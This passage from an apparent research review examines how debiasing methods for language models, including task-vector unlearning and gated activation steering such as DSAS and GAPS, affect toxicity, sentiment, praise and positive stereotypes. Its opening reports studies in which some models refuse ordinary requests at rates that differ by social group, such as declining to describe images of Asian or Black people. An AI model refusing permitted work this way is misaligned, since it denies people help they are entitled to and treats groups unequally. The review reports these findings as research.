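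Two other studies found large differences between models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested how false refusals varied when prompts included a persona from a particular social group. For a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models declined to describe people in images. Qwen2-VL refused for 51% of images of Asian people and 35% of images of Black people, while four of the other models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

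### Sentiment in newer chat models

Some studies of newer chat models measure sentiment by group, but they don't compare the models with their base versions. *From Minds to Models* (2026) analysed 378 responses from three GPT models. Average sentiment was positive for every racial group, from 0.27 for Middle Eastern people to 0.60 for Europeans. The control condition scored 0.35, lower than six of the eight groups. Each group had only 42 responses, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is probably too large to be explained that way.

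*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 on BOLD's gender prompts. Its main results combine toxicity and sentiment into one fairness score from 0 to 1, on which Claude scored 0.67 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.51. Readers can't tell from the combined score whether a model wrote less abuse, less praise or both. Outside researchers also can't measure the effect of preference training on these models, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the base versions.

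*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* includes base versions of the open Chinese models it tests. It compared sentences beginning with "we" and "they", and found that models trained to follow instructions often had smaller differences in sentiment than the base versions. Differences in toxicity were more persistent. These results describe the gaps between the two kinds of sentence, not the overall levels of sentiment or toxicity. The researchers put a neutral sentence before each prompt to avoid refusals, which would also hide any loss of favourable text caused by refusals.

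Researchers disagree about whether more positive text is an improvement. *MASCRDM* (2026), which introduces a system for reducing compliance risks during training, treats BOLD sentiment scores closer to zero as better. By that standard, preference training made Llama 2 worse for nearly every group.

### Subtracting what biased text teaches

Unlearning takes the opposite approach to rewarding good answers. It tries to remove something that a model has already learned. One version uses a task vector, which is the change in a model's parameters after it trains on a particular kind of text:

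task vector = parameters after biased training − original parameters

new parameters = original parameters − λ × task vector

The researcher trains a copy of the model to be biased, records the change in each parameter as a task vector, and subtracts that vector, scaled by a factor λ, from the original model's parameters. If biased training raises one parameter from 0.50 to 0.70, its entry in the task vector is 0.20. With λ = 0.6, the new value is 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.38.

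Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 in *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* Their biased text consisted of about 14,000 examples, drawn from stereotypes in StereoSet and toxic online comments. They compared the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred answer contradicted a stereotype and the rejected one repeated it.

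To measure bias, they calculated the model's perplexity on two sets of sentences about contrasting groups and compared the perplexities with a t-test. The further the t-value is from zero, the stronger the evidence that the model predicts one set better than the other.

| | Bias (t-value) | Perplexity | Accuracy on common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untreated | 7.17 | 8.79 | 59.2% |
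| Task vector | 5.34 | 9.47 | 51.1% |
| DPO | 5.17 | 8.88 | 56.9% |

*Figures from Dige and colleagues.*

The task vector reduced the bias score by 25.5%, while DPO reduced it by 27.9% with less damage to the model's other abilities. On OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, the task vector reduced the score by 40% and DPO by 33%. The task vector is also easier to adjust, since a researcher can change λ without retraining the model.

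The size of the improvement depends on the measure. An earlier version of the study, *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024), reported that Llama 2's preference for stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs fell by 11.8%, from 66.7% to 58.8% of pairs. The ideal is 50%, and the distance from it fell by almost half.

Dige and colleagues did not measure sentiment, regard or the share of favourable text. Their t-value compares how well the model predicts existing sentences about two groups, so it could improve whether the model's own text became positive or neutral. They print a few continuations of BOLD prompts. Given an opening about socialism, the untreated model generated text calling it a "100% evil ideology". The DPO model's text described a system based on "equality, solidarity, and social justice", while the task-vector model produced a dry definition of an economic theory.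 The DPO text is clearly favourable, although Dige and colleagues call it neutral.

The difference in tone fits how the methods work. DPO trains on examples of what to write and what to avoid, while a task vector is built only from text to avoid. DPO's preferred examples contradict stereotypes, but not all of them are compliments. In the DExperts sentiment experiment, subtracting a negative model alone raised the share of positive text much less than also adding a positive model.

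Subtracting the task vector can also remove more than bias. The biased examples teach the copied model to write about social groups as well as to express bias against them, and the task vector includes both changes. With λ = 1, the model's continuation of a prompt about Sikhs drifted off topic and became incoherent. A milder form of this effect could make a model mention a group less often, whether favourably or not.

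Different biases may also need different amounts of correction. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) argues that general unlearning methods can't balance many biases at once while preserving the model's abilities. With a single λ, a setting strong enough to weaken one stereotype might produce blander text about a group that the model already described fairly.

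## Intervening only when toxicity is detected

Subtracting a task vector changes a model's parameters, so it affects everything the model writes. Activation steering leaves the parameters unchanged and instead alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, while it generates text. The strength of the change can vary from word to word, and some recent methods use this to intervene only when the text looks toxic. Favourable text should then be unaffected, provided the detector doesn't wrongly flag it as toxic.

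### The same shift for every word

To build a steering vector, a researcher runs toxic and non-toxic examples through a model and averages the activations for each set:

steering vector = average for non-toxic text − average for toxic text

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average is (4, 1) for toxic text and (1, 2) for non-toxic text, the steering vector is (−3, 1). With α = 1, a typical toxic activation of (4, 1) moves to (1, 2), the non-toxic average. But a harmless compliment with an activation of (1, 5) moves to (−2, 6), which is further from the non-toxic average than before. Such values may have been rare in training, so the model's next word can be odd or off topic.

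Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, using bananas as an inoffensive stand-in for toxicity. They steered a model away from bananas and had it continue "Once upon a time". With a constant shift, the model wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class, as if the prompt came from a programming forum.

### Scaling the shift to the context

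Their own method, DSAS, first appeared in December 2025. It multiplies the shift by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how toxic the current text is:

new activation = old activation + gate × λ × steering vector

Here λ is the overall strength. The gate at each layer is a simple classifier trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and the program recalculates it for every token. If the gate is 0.1 for the compliment above and λ is 1, the activation moves only from (1, 5) to (0.7, 5.1). With DSAS, the model continued the prompt "Once upon a time" with a story about an old man who loved his many children.

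DSAS can be added to several kinds of steering. This table compares it with a constant shift, using prompts written to provoke toxic text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and method | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, untreated | 25.5% | 13.65 | 60.8% |
| with constant shift | 13.7% | 14.27 | 60.0% |
| with DSAS | 8.6% | 14.16 | 59.8% |
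| Gemma 2 2B, untreated | 18.5% | 14.81 | 53.1% |
| with constant shift | 4.5% | 15.52 | 51.8% |
| with DSAS | 3.5% | 14.78 | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untreated | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| with constant shift | 14.2% | 11.12 | 73.1% |
| with DSAS | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |

*Figures from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, rounded.*

For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity within 5% and MMLU within 3% of the untreated model. Because this keeps the damage similar across methods, the benefit of DSAS appears as lower toxicity. In the larger Qwen model, DSAS reduced toxicity by 67%, compared with 52% for the constant shift.

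### Choosing which numbers to shift

DSAS still shifts every number in the activation whenever its gate is open. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) adds two tests for each number.

The first test checks whether each number carries any information about toxicity. The researchers estimate the probability that the number is higher for a random toxic example than for a random non-toxic one. A probability of 0.5 means no information, and GAPS never shifts numbers whose probability is too close to 0.5.

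The second test runs at every token. GAPS models the number's values as one bell curve for toxic text and another for non-toxic text, and shifts the number only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. Suppose all the curves in the example above are equally wide. Both numbers in the compliment's activation, (1, 5), are closer to the non-toxic averages of 1 and 2 than to the toxic averages of 4 and 1, so GAPS would leave the compliment unchanged even if the DSAS gate wrongly rated it as toxic.

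Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with ten continuations each:

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untreated | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| with DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| with DSAS and GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, untreated | 6.42% | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| with DSAS | 4.06% | 13.80 | 0.545 |
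| with DSAS and GAPS | 2.32% | 14.07 | 0.538 |

*Figures from Fereidouni and colleagues. MMLU is the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer.*

The results for a constant shift appear only in charts, where its perplexity is higher than DSAS's at the same level of toxicity. On Gemma 3, adding GAPS cut the number of toxic continuations from 176 to 24 out of 5,000. Most of the improvement came from the second test. On Qwen 3, the second test alone did slightly better (1.86%) than both tests together.

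### Harmless text with a high toxicity score

The main experiments on both methods measure toxicity and general ability but don't report sentiment or regard for any social group. A model could produce much less praise without a large change in either ability measure, because MMLU scores answers to multiple-choice questions and perplexity measures how well the model predicts human-written Wikipedia sentences.

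The gate's effect on favourable text depends on how it scores that text. The DSAS gate gave low scores to a few Wikipedia passages, including one about a castle and one about a football club. It was less reliable on 600 human-labelled comments, half of them toxic, with an accuracy between 76% and 80%, depending on the model.

That accuracy implies a minimum amount of steering for harmless comments. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that the gate's scores are well calibrated, so about 30% of comments with a score of 0.3 are toxic. When a calibrated gate scores equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the harmless ones must have an average score at least as high as the gate's error rate, which is 20% to 24% in this case. The researchers often set λ to 2 with DSAS, which would give harmless comments, on average, at least 40% of the shift they would get from constant steering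 at a strength of 1. The calculation is approximate because the program applies the gate to single tokens, while this test used averages over whole comments.

The average could also hide differences between groups. Like other toxicity classifiers, the gate may react to mentions of minority groups, and with only 32 toxic examples, much depends on which groups happen to appear. If the gate scored "She was proud to be a nurse" at 0.1 and "She was proud to be gay" at 0.6, the second sentence would receive six times as much steering, although both are favourable.

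GAPS offers some protection against such errors, but less than the two-number example suggests. With 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic examples, a number passes the first test if its probability is above about 0.54 or below about 0.46. At 0.54, the two bell curves almost coincide. If they are equally wide, GAPS would shift about 47% of the values from non-toxic text because they fall on the toxic side of the midpoint. Numbers that separate the two kinds of text more clearly would cause fewer mistakes.

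### A similar method that did measure regard

The closest published test comes from Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, a method that steers when a classifier detects bias instead of toxicity. They had six chat models continue 400 texts about four social groups, and measured sentiment, toxicity and regard before and after steering:

| Model | Sentiment | Toxicity | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|
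| Llama 2 7B | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.012 → 0.014 | 0.54 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.011 → 0.008 | 0.51 → 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.008 → 0.007 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.018 → 0.012 | 0.69 → 0.84 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.69 → 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.015 → 0.018 | 0.53 → 0.54 |

*Figures from Li and colleagues, rounded. Higher regard is more favourable.*

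Regard rose in all six models and toxicity fell in four. Llama 3 8B's text became less positive in sentiment but more positive in regard. AXOLOTL's rewriting had the opposite effect on text by the Llama 2 models.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that favourable text survived. Li and colleagues give one regard score per model, averaged over the four groups, and it could rise just because hostile text became neutral. Their published examples start from hostile prompts, which leave little favourable text to lose. After a prompt attacking 55-year-old grandfathers, one untreated model added more insults. The steered version wrote that "not all 55-year-old grandfathers are the same", which is fairer but isn't really praise. After a prompt attacking transgender men, the steered model declined to join in and wrote that everyone deserves respect. As with Llama 2's refusals, the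 polite wording could be scored as positive sentiment.

The steering vector may even favour neutral text. Li and colleagues built it from multiple-choice questions in which the biased answer names a person and the unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information. In one question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting, and the model must say who forgot it. The vector therefore points away from stereotypes but also towards withholding an answer. Vectors for different kinds of bias, such as age and religion, had a cosine similarity above 0.90, which is consistent with them all encoding a general tendency to hedge.

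The detector helped on those questions. Llama 3 8B answered 71% correctly without steering, 62% with a constant shift and 90% when the shift depended on the detector. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test on generated text, so this comparison doesn't show whether the detector also protects favourable descriptions.

### Whether toxicity and sentiment share a direction

Even a shift applied at the right moment can change more than toxicity. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe a common hypothesis that different concepts lie along roughly perpendicular directions in a model's activations. If that held for toxicity and sentiment, a researcher could reduce one without touching the other. The immediate effect of a steering vector on sentiment is:

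change in sentiment = α × length of steering vector × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the sentiment direction. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero and sentiment stays the same. At 60 degrees, half of the shift also moves the text along the sentiment direction.

There appear to be no published measurements of how intervening only when toxicity is detected affects positive sentiment. In *From Black Box to Controller* (October 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues tested steering for toxicity and for sentiment with the same method. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. For each task, they found the features that were active more often in the desired kind of text and amplified them.

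On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, sentiment steering made 98.4% of continuations positive, while perplexity rose from 29.3 to 33.8. In the detoxification test, the probability of toxic text fell from 0.520 to 0.008. But Chen and colleagues did not report the toxicity of the sentiment-steered text or the sentiment of the detoxified text, so their results don't show whether steering one attribute affects the other.

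Their samples suggest some overlap between negative sentiment and toxicity. When they steered the model strongly towards negative sentiment, it continued "I want to know" with a string of insults and a swearword. When they steered it towards positive sentiment, it continued with "how successful I am in my life".

Toxicity may not have a single direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that several methods produced nearly the same sentiment direction. By contrast, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports two failed attempts to find a usable toxicity direction from text about minorities, one of which made the model's output unintelligible. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) found several distinct toxic directions in GPT-2, and each could be at a different angle to the sentiment direction.

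Even if the two vectors were at right angles, steering one concept could still affect the other, because later layers can mix them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards dozens of behaviours and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a side effect, and the similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation. Some effects had opposite signs depending on which behaviour was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness.

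Steering may also flatten text by making it less emotional. A shift towards positive sentiment alone would not have this effect, because it would make neutral text warmer as well as hostile text milder. But toxic examples tend to be emotional and non-toxic ones are often plain, so a vector built from them could also point from emotional to plain writing. Such a vector could weaken praise even if it were orthogonal to sentiment. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring where hostile, neutral and favourable sentences about the same group fall along the steering vector. If the favourable sentences fell between the hostile and neutral ones, steering would tend to push them towards neutral.

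### The missing experiment

A direct test would run the same steering on demographic prompts and report the shares of positive, neutral and negative regard for each group at each steering strength. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* already measures toxicity and average sentiment for each group in BOLD, so a test based on its setup would mainly need to add steering and a regard classifier.

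Generating 100 continuations for each of the 60 regard templates would produce 6,000 texts per setting. Testing a constant shift, DSAS, and DSAS with GAPS at four strengths each, plus the untreated model, would require 13 settings and 78,000 texts. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 for each of their models. The experiment should count refusals separately and measure toxicity on a second set of more hostile prompts to avoid a floor effect.

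Researchers should compare the methods at strengths that reduce toxicity equally. If the constant shift then reduced favourable text and DSAS did not, the gate would be preserving that text. If DSAS reduced favourable text about gay people more than about straight people, the gate's scores would help explain why. Researchers could record these scores for pairs of sentences that differ only in the group, such as "The gay man was known for his kindness" and "The straight man was known for his kindness". This test requires no generated text, so anyone with a trained gate could run it first.

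## Whether neutral text is a loss

A steering experiment could measure how much favourable text disappears, but whether this is a loss depends on what a model ought to write about people. Researchers who test debiasing methods have taken different positions on this, often only implicitly, through the scoring rule they choose.

### No colour that the prompt doesn't call for

The scoring rule that Kim and colleagues used for KLAAD treats neutral text as the ideal. The argument for neutrality is that a prompt such as "The woman was described as" contains no information about the woman, so a model has no more basis for calling her inspiring than terrible.

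Models tend to add praise unprompted. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that descriptions of imaginary people became more positive as the model supplied more detail. The study suggests that this helps explain why simulations based on those descriptions gave skewed answers, particularly on social issues. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models leaned moderately towards socially approved and harm-averse answers, compared with a human reference. But it found no clear tendency to soften emotions, so the models were not warmer in general.

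The argument for the scoring rule applies only to sentiment that the prompt doesn't call for, but the rule penalises all sentiment. A continuation that mentions an actor's award will usually score worse than one that leaves it out, even if the award is real.

Kim and colleagues warn that defining fairness by benchmark scores could remove ways of writing that are common in some communities, because those styles depart from a presumed "neutral" standard. A model could look less biased while being less inclusive. For example, a neutral obituary would seem cold in a community where obituaries are full of praise.

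### A limit on negative text

*ROBBIE* calls only for models to "sufficiently respect all subgroups", which in practice means keeping hostile text about each group below a limit while letting the amount of praise vary. This is reasonable if an insult does more harm than a missing compliment, and it gives developers no reason to make text about well-treated groups worse. People may also find it easier to agree on what counts as abuse than on how much praise each group should get.

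The limit is hard to set. *ROBBIE* bases it on the model's own overall rate, so a more hostile model gets a higher limit. *ROBBIE* also recommends tracking the rate for the worst-treated group, which partly makes up for this. A fixed limit, such as 2% of continuations, would express the principle more directly.

Limiting hostile text also fails to prevent harm from unequal praise. If a model drafts job references that call men "brilliant" and women "competent", neither word is insulting, but the women are less likely to get the job.

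Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* that a favourable bias can also hurt third parties. They had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post got four versions, one for each combination of male or female writer and male or female other person. Four models then judged who was at fault.

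Changing a gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. The other person's gender had the larger effect. Making that person a woman multiplied the odds that the model would blame the writer by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

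Counting hostile text about men and women separately could easily miss this penalty, because it falls on writers of both genders and depends on whom they are in conflict with. A defender of the harm-avoidance view could reply that unfair blame is also a harm and should count toward the limit. That is fair, but then a toxicity or regard classifier alone can't measure the limit.

### Taking praise away from everyone

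A developer can remove praise and still satisfy either of these positions, because the neutrality rule favours removing it and the harm-avoidance rule doesn't cover it. Mittelstadt and colleagues give a reason to object, which is that if levelling down leaves some people worse off and nobody better off, it is hard to say for whom it is an improvement. Strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, can still defend levelling down, but most egalitarians also care how well off people are.

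One court case they discuss resembles the problem of favourable text, because the benefit at stake was a form of praise. A school district refused a student entry to the National Honor Society partly because she was pregnant. She won her case, but the district responded by cancelling the ceremony and leaving the programme, which left her without the honour and took it away from the other students.

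The argument applies only partly to generated text. A missed case in cancer screening harms an actual patient, but a continuation of "The woman worked as" isn't about anyone, so no particular woman loses when "a surgeon" becomes "an office worker". The loss is clearer when the model writes about a real person, as in a reference letter or a biography. It may also matter to readers who repeatedly see flat descriptions of people like themselves.

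Once a text has given someone credit for what they did, further praise is exaggeration, and removing it takes away nothing they were owed. The objection to levelling down therefore applies to the loss of deserved praise, which is only part of the text with positive sentiment or regard.

For that category, the objection is in one respect stronger than for many other goods. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when a good is scarce and one group has an entrenched advantage, as with funding for men's college sports. Accurate praise in a biography isn't scarce, since describing one scientist's discoveries takes nothing from another. This doesn't hold for comparative praise, because if a model calls every applicant the best candidate, the phrase becomes useless to all of them.

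Levelling down does harm partly through the message it sends. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, and residents could see that it would rather have no pools than integrated ones. Readers of a debiased model's output don't see the praise the model would otherwise have written, so this part of the argument is weaker for text.

Flattening also removes insults, so a group that loses some praise may still be better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues would tolerate a loss only where it is necessary to improve another group's position. Under a similar test for text, the loss of praise would be avoidable if some other method could remove the same amount of hostile text and keep more of the deserved praise.

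There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in text. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) compared fairness methods for generative models, partly on Wikipedia biographies, and concluded that their gains came from redistributing errors across groups instead of helping every group. It also found that producing the right proportion of output about each group is almost no guide to the quality of that output. But the study measured quality, not tone, so the errors it reports aren't losses of praise.

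### Praise that is a stereotype

Some favourable text may not be worth keeping. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders, then searched for words that distinguished each group from white people and men, whom American writing tends to treat as the default.

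For each word, they compared its odds in the two sets of descriptions:

log-odds ratio = ln(odds of the word for the group ÷ odds of the word for the default group)

If "petite" made up 1% of the words about Asian women and 0.1% of those about white people, the log-odds ratio would be about 2.3. The team divided this ratio by its standard error to get a z-score and kept words that scored above 1.96. The full method also adjusts for how common each word is in the other descriptions. For a group such as Asian women, a word had to score above 1.96 against both white people and men.

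| Group | Some of the distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White people | blue, fair, blonde, freckles |
| Black people | strength, resilience, powerful, community |
| Middle Eastern people | religious, traditional, headscarf, culture |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, silky, golden |
| Latina women | vibrant, curvaceous, rhythm, beautiful |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, expectations, societal |

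*Words from Cheng and colleagues.*

None of the distinguishing words in Cheng and colleagues' main results is negative in sentiment. On VADER's scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93, so a sentiment test would count nearly all of them as favourable. Yet the words for Asian women match an old stereotype of them as exotic and submissive, and "resilience" appears mostly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. The researchers cite work linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health, and argue that the ideal makes hardship seem normal.

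Even praise that contradicts a stereotype can draw attention to it. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women and "leader" only for Black people, as if these qualities needed pointing out. The pattern continued in short stories, where "martial arts" distinguished Asian characters, while the distinguishing words for default groups were ordinary ones like "town" and "shop".

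When Cheng and colleagues checked the models' descriptions against a list of stereotypes about Black people, they found flattering ones such as "tall" and "athletic" but no hostile ones such as "violent" or "lazy". They suggest that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias may explain this, since the most relevant criterion in its published guidelines for raters was whether a text denigrates a protected group. They couldn't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its methods.

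People seem to apply a similar double standard. Siy and Cheryan (2016) note that growing disapproval of prejudice has made negative stereotypes less common but has had little effect on positive ones, which can pass as appreciation, though their targets may not hear them that way. Asian Americans reacted badly when white Americans told them that "Asians are good at math", according to *negative effects of positive stereotypes*, a University of Washington lab's summary of its research. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) list earlier findings that positive stereotypes can worsen performance, steer people into particular careers and subject them to unfairly high expectations.

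Czopp, Kay and Cheryan (2015) reviewed research on positive stereotypes in *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful* and concluded that they also help justify inequality between groups.

Newer models still associate groups with particular traits. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, and they recorded which other traits the model added. They then asked 247 people in the UK which associations reinforced a harmful stereotype.

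Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that the raters judged harmful. Some weren't hostile in tone. For example, all 23 models linked nonbinary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference, even though it sounds more welcoming.

Automatic checks may miss flattering stereotypes too. In *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), words such as "athletic" and "nurturing" made a model less likely to label a sentence as a stereotype.

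Praise in general isn't suspect. "She was a witty speaker" describes an individual, and praise that a model gives equally to every group doesn't single anyone out. Researchers could separate such praise from stereotyped praise by running Cheng and colleagues' word test on favourable text from before and after debiasing. If "petite" and "resilient" became rarer while "witty" and "generous" remained, the fall in favourable text would be an improvement. Researchers would still have to read the words in context because some differences are accurate, as when a description of a Muslim woman mentions a hijab because she wears one.

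### An actor and a cruel king

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out that a prompt such as "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the answer should show the world as it is or as it should be. Without that information, there is no correct answer to compare the text with. Real requests usually provide more guidance.

One biography prompt in BOLD reads "Darryl M. Bell is an American actor best known for his". In Kim and colleagues' test, KLAAD continued it with a "2016 role as a bartender in the hit show 'Empire'". One version of Synthetic Debiasing continued it with a "compassionate role as an AIDS caregiver" and described Bell as an advocate for solar power. Bell is in fact best known for playing Ron Johnson in the sitcom *A Different World*.

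Both continuations are wrong, though KLAAD's is plain and Synthetic Debiasing's is warm. A sentiment score would hardly distinguish KLAAD's continuation from a correct answer, which would be about as plain. The right amount of warmth also depends on the text's purpose. An encyclopedia entry needs only the role, but a speech at an awards dinner should probably also say why audiences loved it. A model trained to write at one level of warmth would write one of these badly.

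Debiasing can directly reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that some models correctly identified occupations in which women were overrepresented, but changed their answer to "neither" when a prompt told them to be fair. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) also warns that forcing models to treat groups identically can cause serious factual errors.

Hostile text can be appropriate in fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters, from heroes to villains. One was Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic young king from *Game of Thrones*, surrounded by a starving crowd. In the original scene, someone throws filth at him and he demands the culprit's head. A version in which he forgives the culprit would score better on toxicity, sentiment and regard, but it would be out of character.

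Another language model rated how well each performance fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, although a comparison between characters can't establish that cause. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. Since a skilled manipulator may sound pleasant, a poor portrayal of a villain could be more toxic than a good one.

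A story that suits its purpose can still contribute to a stereotype. One story about a cruel king doesn't show how a model portrays a group, but if the villains in a thousand stories usually came from the same minority, the pattern would be a problem. For open-ended requests like these, Wang and colleagues recommend leaving the choice to the user. They cite Google Translate, which offers both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender.
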